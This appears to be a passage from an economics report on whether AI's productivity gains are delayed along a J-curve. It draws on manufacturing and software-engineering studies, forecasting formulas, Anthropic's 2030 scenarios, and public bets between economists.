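The most direct test of the J-curve for AI is a study of manufacturing that Brynjolfsson co-wrote, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It uses data collected with the US Census Bureau on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021. The study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, such as machine vision.

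Adopters' productivity at first fell by 1.33 percentage points relative to other businesses. After the researchers corrected for differences between businesses that chose AI and those that did not, the estimated short-run loss was as large as about 60 points. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the two estimates are far apart and such corrections often rely on a subset of firms whose decision to adopt AI depended on some outside factor. The loss for those firms may be far from typical.

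Older businesses lost the most. About a third of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production against targets. Businesses with strategies aimed at growth lost less, and those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster afterwards. That last result covers only surviving businesses, so it leaves out any that adopted AI, lost money and closed.

McElheran and colleagues' results point more to a real delay than to a measurement error. Adopters accumulated more half-finished goods and their profits fell, which suggests that adoption disrupted production. Abandoning a good management practice is also a real loss and doesn't build any asset. Some of the measured dip may still be hidden investment, such as the hours employees spend learning a new system.

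### How code review can absorb the gains from AI

Gains from AI should be easy to find in software development, since programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. But Rinehart (2026), reviewing the research in testimony to the US Senate, warned that faster work on individual tasks does not automatically make a firm more productive. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, show how gains on individual tasks can fail to raise the firm's productivity.

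Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because the time firms spend on security checks, legal approval and trials varies widely, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firms are growing.

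They studied AI assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, and AI agents, which can complete long tasks with limited supervision. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check.

| Measure of coding | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
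| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the effect on commits was. Chen and Stratton then counted the tasks and whole projects the firms finished. Both rose slightly after adoption, but by too little to distinguish from zero. For agents, the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

The firms might have been finishing the same number of tasks, but larger ones, which would hide a real gain. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change. There is also no clear sign that firms produced the same amount with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after firms adopted agents, although a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers remains possible.

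Code review held back much of the gain from agents. Firms usually require an engineer to read and approve new code before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and engineers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

In an invented example, a team submits 100 pull requests a week and has 100 hours to review them, at one hour each. Agents raise submissions by 23%, to 123. If each review also takes 10% longer, the team needs 135 hours to approve everything. Unless engineers spend less time writing code and more time checking it, the team can approve only 91 requests a week, fewer than before, and the rest wait in a queue.

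Early electric factories had a similar problem when they put new motors in an old layout. Firms using AI may be able to speed up review by training more reviewers, automating some of the checks or reserving human attention for risky changes. If they do, Chen and Stratton have observed a delay in AI's effect on output. If careful human review remains necessary and slow, that effect may stay small.

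Measurement error in the national accounts can't explain this result, because Chen and Stratton counted completed work directly. Their count would still miss time engineers spent designing a better review process, but the longer reviews and extra corrections suggest that most of the problem was real. The data end in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for only a short time. The agents have kept improving since then, so the bottleneck may already have changed.

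### Why national figures can't settle the question

A real delay, a measurement error and a small effect can all produce modest TFP growth today. If there is a real delay, AI has not yet made the economy much more efficient but later will. If there is a measurement error, AI has already raised output, but some of that output is uncounted intangible capital. If the effect is small, AI has raised productivity only slightly and will not raise it much further.

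The J-curve formula gives a wide range for true TFP growth, depending on how fast hidden AI investment is growing. This example uses Li's figure of 0.7% for measured TFP growth and assumes that hidden AI investment equals 2% of output and that measured capital grows by 3% a year. If hidden investment is growing by 40% a year, true TFP growth is about 1.4%. If it is growing by 5%, true growth is about 0.7%, so the official figure is nearly right. The assumed inputs are illustrative because nobody records the actual ones. Spending on data centres is a poor substitute, since most of the hidden investment happens in the companies that use AI, not in those that build the computing capacity.

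AI's contribution is hard to identify even in recorded activity. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, had to estimate its influence indirectly from industry data. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower input use, but they qualify this with results from an alternative model.

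The figures also vary too much from quarter to quarter to reveal an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure of TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at an annual rate of 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. Revisions add uncertainty. In March 2026, the BLS raised its estimate of average labour productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because it had revised its estimates of past hours worked.

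The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tries to separate a lasting change from this noise. It uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth, and estimates which it is in. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance of a fast period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP.

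They then ran the same model on data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The results were again more optimistic for labour productivity than for TFP, and neither was certain. So economists might see mixed figures like today's early in a boom. But the model uses only productivity data, and heavy investment in a technology that later disappoints would also raise labour productivity ahead of TFP.

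## What does the argument imply for forecasting AI's economic effects?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson wanted forecasters to rely less on past productivity growth and to study the technologies that already exist. Past productivity growth is a poor guide, though their test of this claim is weak. But studying the technologies hasn't produced agreement, and economists using nearly the same formula have made forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

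### Does one decade's growth predict the next?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took US data from 1948 to 2016 and compared average productivity growth over ten-year periods with average growth over the ten years before. For labour productivity, in per cent a year, they found:

next decade's growth = 1.949 + 0.086 × last decade's growth

This equation predicts productivity growth of 2.06% after a decade of 1.3% growth and 2.19% after a decade of 2.8% growth, so the whole slowdown lowers the forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points. The coefficient of 0.086 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.177. The R² is 0.009, so past growth accounts for less than 1% of the variation in later growth. The results for TFP are similar, with a coefficient of 0.136 and an R² of 0.023.

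The regression has 50 observations, but they overlap heavily. For example, the decades starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years. The 68 years of data contain only six complete decades that don't overlap, which gives five pairs of consecutive decades. When the authors group the errors by decade to allow for this, the standard error rises to 0.284. The usual 95% range for the coefficient then runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, and with so few decades even that range is probably too narrow. The test finds no sign that slow growth persists, but it would probably have missed moderate persistence.

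If growth in one decade is a poor predictor of growth in the next, optimists also can't treat fast growth in the 2020s as a reason to expect fast growth in the 2030s. The equation contains no information about AI, but it predicted growth of about 2.1% a year after the slow decade. Actual growth since the end of 2019 has been 2.2% a year, so a return to the historical average would have been a good forecast.

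### Counting the jobs a technology could save

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson work through two examples, the first of which is autonomous vehicles. In 2016, private employers in the US had 122 million workers, of whom 3.5 million drove trucks, taxis, buses and other vehicles. If autonomous vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same driving, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers, and output per worker would rise by 1.7% (122/120 ≈ 1.017). Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

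Call centres employed about 2.2 million people in 2015. If AI answered enough calls to reduce that workforce by 60%, the same arithmetic gives a productivity gain of about 1%, or 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Together, the two examples would offset almost a fifth of the 1.5-point slowdown.

These calculations estimate what is possible and give no dates. They leave out the people who build, maintain and supervise the new systems, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expected the extra engineering jobs to outnumber the lost driving jobs at first. They also cite Frank Levy's more cautious forecast that the number of long-distance truck drivers would grow by about 2% between 2014 and 2024, and that the number of customer service representatives would stay level.

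A ten-year transition starting in 2017 would be nearly complete by now. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still do nearly all commercial driving, so most of the 0.17-point gain has yet to occur. The technology for the call-centre example is much further along, because AI systems can now hold a fluent conversation. Its effect on jobs is harder to isolate. A June article in Fortune (2026) reports that the effect Brynjolfsson measures on entry-level jobs grew by roughly half a percentage point a month up to April 2026. That matches the direction of the example, but it doesn't measure call-centre employment, and weaker hiring raises productivity only if firms maintain their output.

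### One formula, two very different forecasts

A more systematic method adds up savings across all the tasks in the economy. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in 2024 to forecast AI's effect on TFP. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their shared formula:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share profitable to automate × cost saving × labour share

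The exposed share covers tasks that AI could affect. The cost saving applies to labour costs, so the last term scales it down to a saving on total costs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for AI exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
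| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's inputs imply about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be too small to detect in national statistics. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 0.68 points, enough to more than double the TFP growth rate of 2005–2022. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all shift the estimate in the same direction, so together they produce a roughly tenfold gap.

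Acemoglu's figure for all of AI is less than half of the 0.17 percentage points that Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated for vehicles alone. Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu estimated total factor productivity (TFP), while Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated labour productivity. When a company replaces a driver with an expensive machine, labour productivity rises by the full labour saving, whereas TFP rises only by what is left after paying for the machine.

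### Where delay enters the formula

Delay lowers the share of tasks that firms automate within the forecast period. If firms take 20 years to automate half of the exposed tasks, but Aghion and Bunel are otherwise right, the total gain is still 6.8%, or about 0.34 percentage points a year. A forecaster who looks only at the first few years will struggle to tell a large, slow gain from a small one.

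The formula has no term for complementary investment, so it can produce a slow rise in measured productivity but not the early dip of the J-curve.

A forecast that leaves out complements also values each task as firms perform it now. Applied to factory electrification, it would have counted the savings on power but probably missed the larger gains from the assembly line. So it predicts too much growth early on and possibly too little later.

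The task-by-task method also gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity, and the extra growth stops once firms have automated the tasks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare inventions that raise growth only temporarily to the light bulb. If AI instead has the longer-lasting effects of a general purpose technology, the method's estimates are too low for any long horizon.

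### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, separate what AI can do from how much people use it. They multiply the share of tasks AI affects by a diffusion share, which is the fraction of the time people use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts but firms use it for only 40% of reviews, the diffusion share for that task is 40%. Both shares rise over time along S-shaped curves.

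The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how people see the technology's economic promise and in any regulation that alarming forecasts might prompt. Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the unemployment rates for the two larger scenarios.

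| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain when AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Effect on TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Effect on GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | Little changed | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

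GDP rises by more than TFP because automation moves work from people to machines, which draws in extra investment. In the extreme scenario, annual GDP growth reaches 15%.

Slow adoption alone would remove two-thirds of the TFP gain from AI with the extreme scenario's capabilities. With a diffusion share of 60%, the paper's simplified formula gives a gain of 14.4%. With the modest scenario's share of 20%, the gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.8 is the gain from using AI, in logarithms.

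All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. The 14% figure is based on how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, and Korinek and colleagues call it conservative. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so productivity data from the next year will be of little help in judging which is most accurate.

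The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason it stops at 2030. It includes the time displaced workers need to find new jobs, but not the adjustment costs for firms that produce a J-curve. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists unresolved criticisms from outside economists. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

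### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity growth in US private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the terms of the bet, and Marketplace (2025) reports that the stakes are $400.

Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation*, summarising a 2026 Bloomberg report, quotes Gordon as saying he is "clearly going to lose". He also estimates that about a third of American white-collar jobs will change fundamentally or disappear within five years, although he had previously called AI's effect evolutionary.

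The arithmetic favors Brynjolfsson. If productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year up to the third quarter of 2026, it needs to average only about 1.0% for the rest of the decade to reach 1.8% overall. The 1.1% average that Gordon gave for the 2010s would be just enough. Revisions could still narrow this margin. At the 2.0% average that the official figures showed before the March 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson would need about 1.4% for the rest of the decade.

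Winning the bet would be weak evidence about AI, though. According to the BLS, productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, so the bet's threshold is slightly below the long-run average. The bet is a good test of Gordon's expectation that slow growth would continue, but not of what caused the recovery, which began before firms had spent much on generative AI.

Rock also expects Brynjolfsson to win. He attributes AI's probable contribution so far to the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is too new to show up in national figures, which is consistent with a lag of about a decade. Rock and Brynjolfsson also have a commercial interest in AI adoption, because they and Andrew McAfee, who reported Rock's view, co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

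### Will AI's lag be shorter than electricity's?

Electrification took about forty years to transform factories. McAfee expects generative AI to spread much faster than earlier general purpose technologies. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office can start using AI over its existing internet connection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave another reason in 2017. When one driverless car encounters an unusual situation, every car on the same network can learn from it, while each factory manager had to learn electric production largely from scratch.

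AI may also help build its own complements. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, clean old data and draft training material for staff. Korinek and colleagues model a related effect, AI speeding up the discovery of new ideas, and find that it has little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. They think this is probably an underestimate because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

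By contrast, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding but expect growth to follow with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, still far above the recent pace. Frey expects less, arguing that AI creates a bottleneck that the personal computer and the internet largely avoided. The slow code reviews at firms using AI agents are an example of such a bottleneck.

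AI's capabilities are improving at a pace unlike electricity's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks. At that pace, the length would grow about tenfold a year and more than 3,000-fold in three and a half years. Over the same period, the share of work done with AI grows about threefold in Anthropic's modest scenario and 21-fold in its extreme one. The two measures have different units, and a share can't exceed 100%, but even in the extreme scenario use grows far more slowly than capability.

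Better models don't shorten every part of the lag. A hospital can install a diagnostic system in an afternoon and still need months to test it on its own patients, agree who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. Doctors also have to learn when to trust it, which takes experience with cases where it was wrong. More reliable models would speed up some of this work, but regulators and managers may also demand more evidence before they let a more capable system act without supervision.

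The lag seems likely to be shorter than forty years because most firms already have access to AI, while lack of access to electricity held back half of American factories until 1919. How long firms will take to reorganise is uncertain. New companies could shorten this stage by designing their work around AI from the start, since they have no old methods to give up.

### Can an argument from delay be proved wrong?

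Someone who believes AI's gains are delayed can explain weak productivity by saying that firms are still investing, and strong productivity by saying that the investment is paying off. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, on whether AI has a J-curve that explains its absence from the national figures: "Maybe not." No productivity figure could settle that question without a deadline, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) gave none. They wrote that false hopes would reveal themselves if productivity growth never recovered, but at any given date a recovery could still be ahead.

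Past technologies don't give a clear deadline for AI's economic effects either. The lag was 25 years for computers and 40 for electricity. A lag in that range for AI would end between 2042 and 2062, if counted from either the 2017 paper or ChatGPT's release in 2022.

The objection is weaker against a forecaster who says how likely each date is, because the prediction of a delayed gain then loses credibility as years pass without one. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AI will never bring a large productivity gain and a 50% chance that the gain will begin within the next 20 years, with every year equally likely. After ten years without a gain, half of the possible start dates have passed, and the probability that the gain is still coming should fall from 50% to 33%. After 20 years without a gain, it should be zero.

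Public bets also require forecasters to be specific. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At those odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. If MacAskill's side wins, AI's lag will have been far shorter than electricity's. If it loses, a large gain could still come later or be spread over more years, so the result would not refute the argument that AI's gains are delayed.
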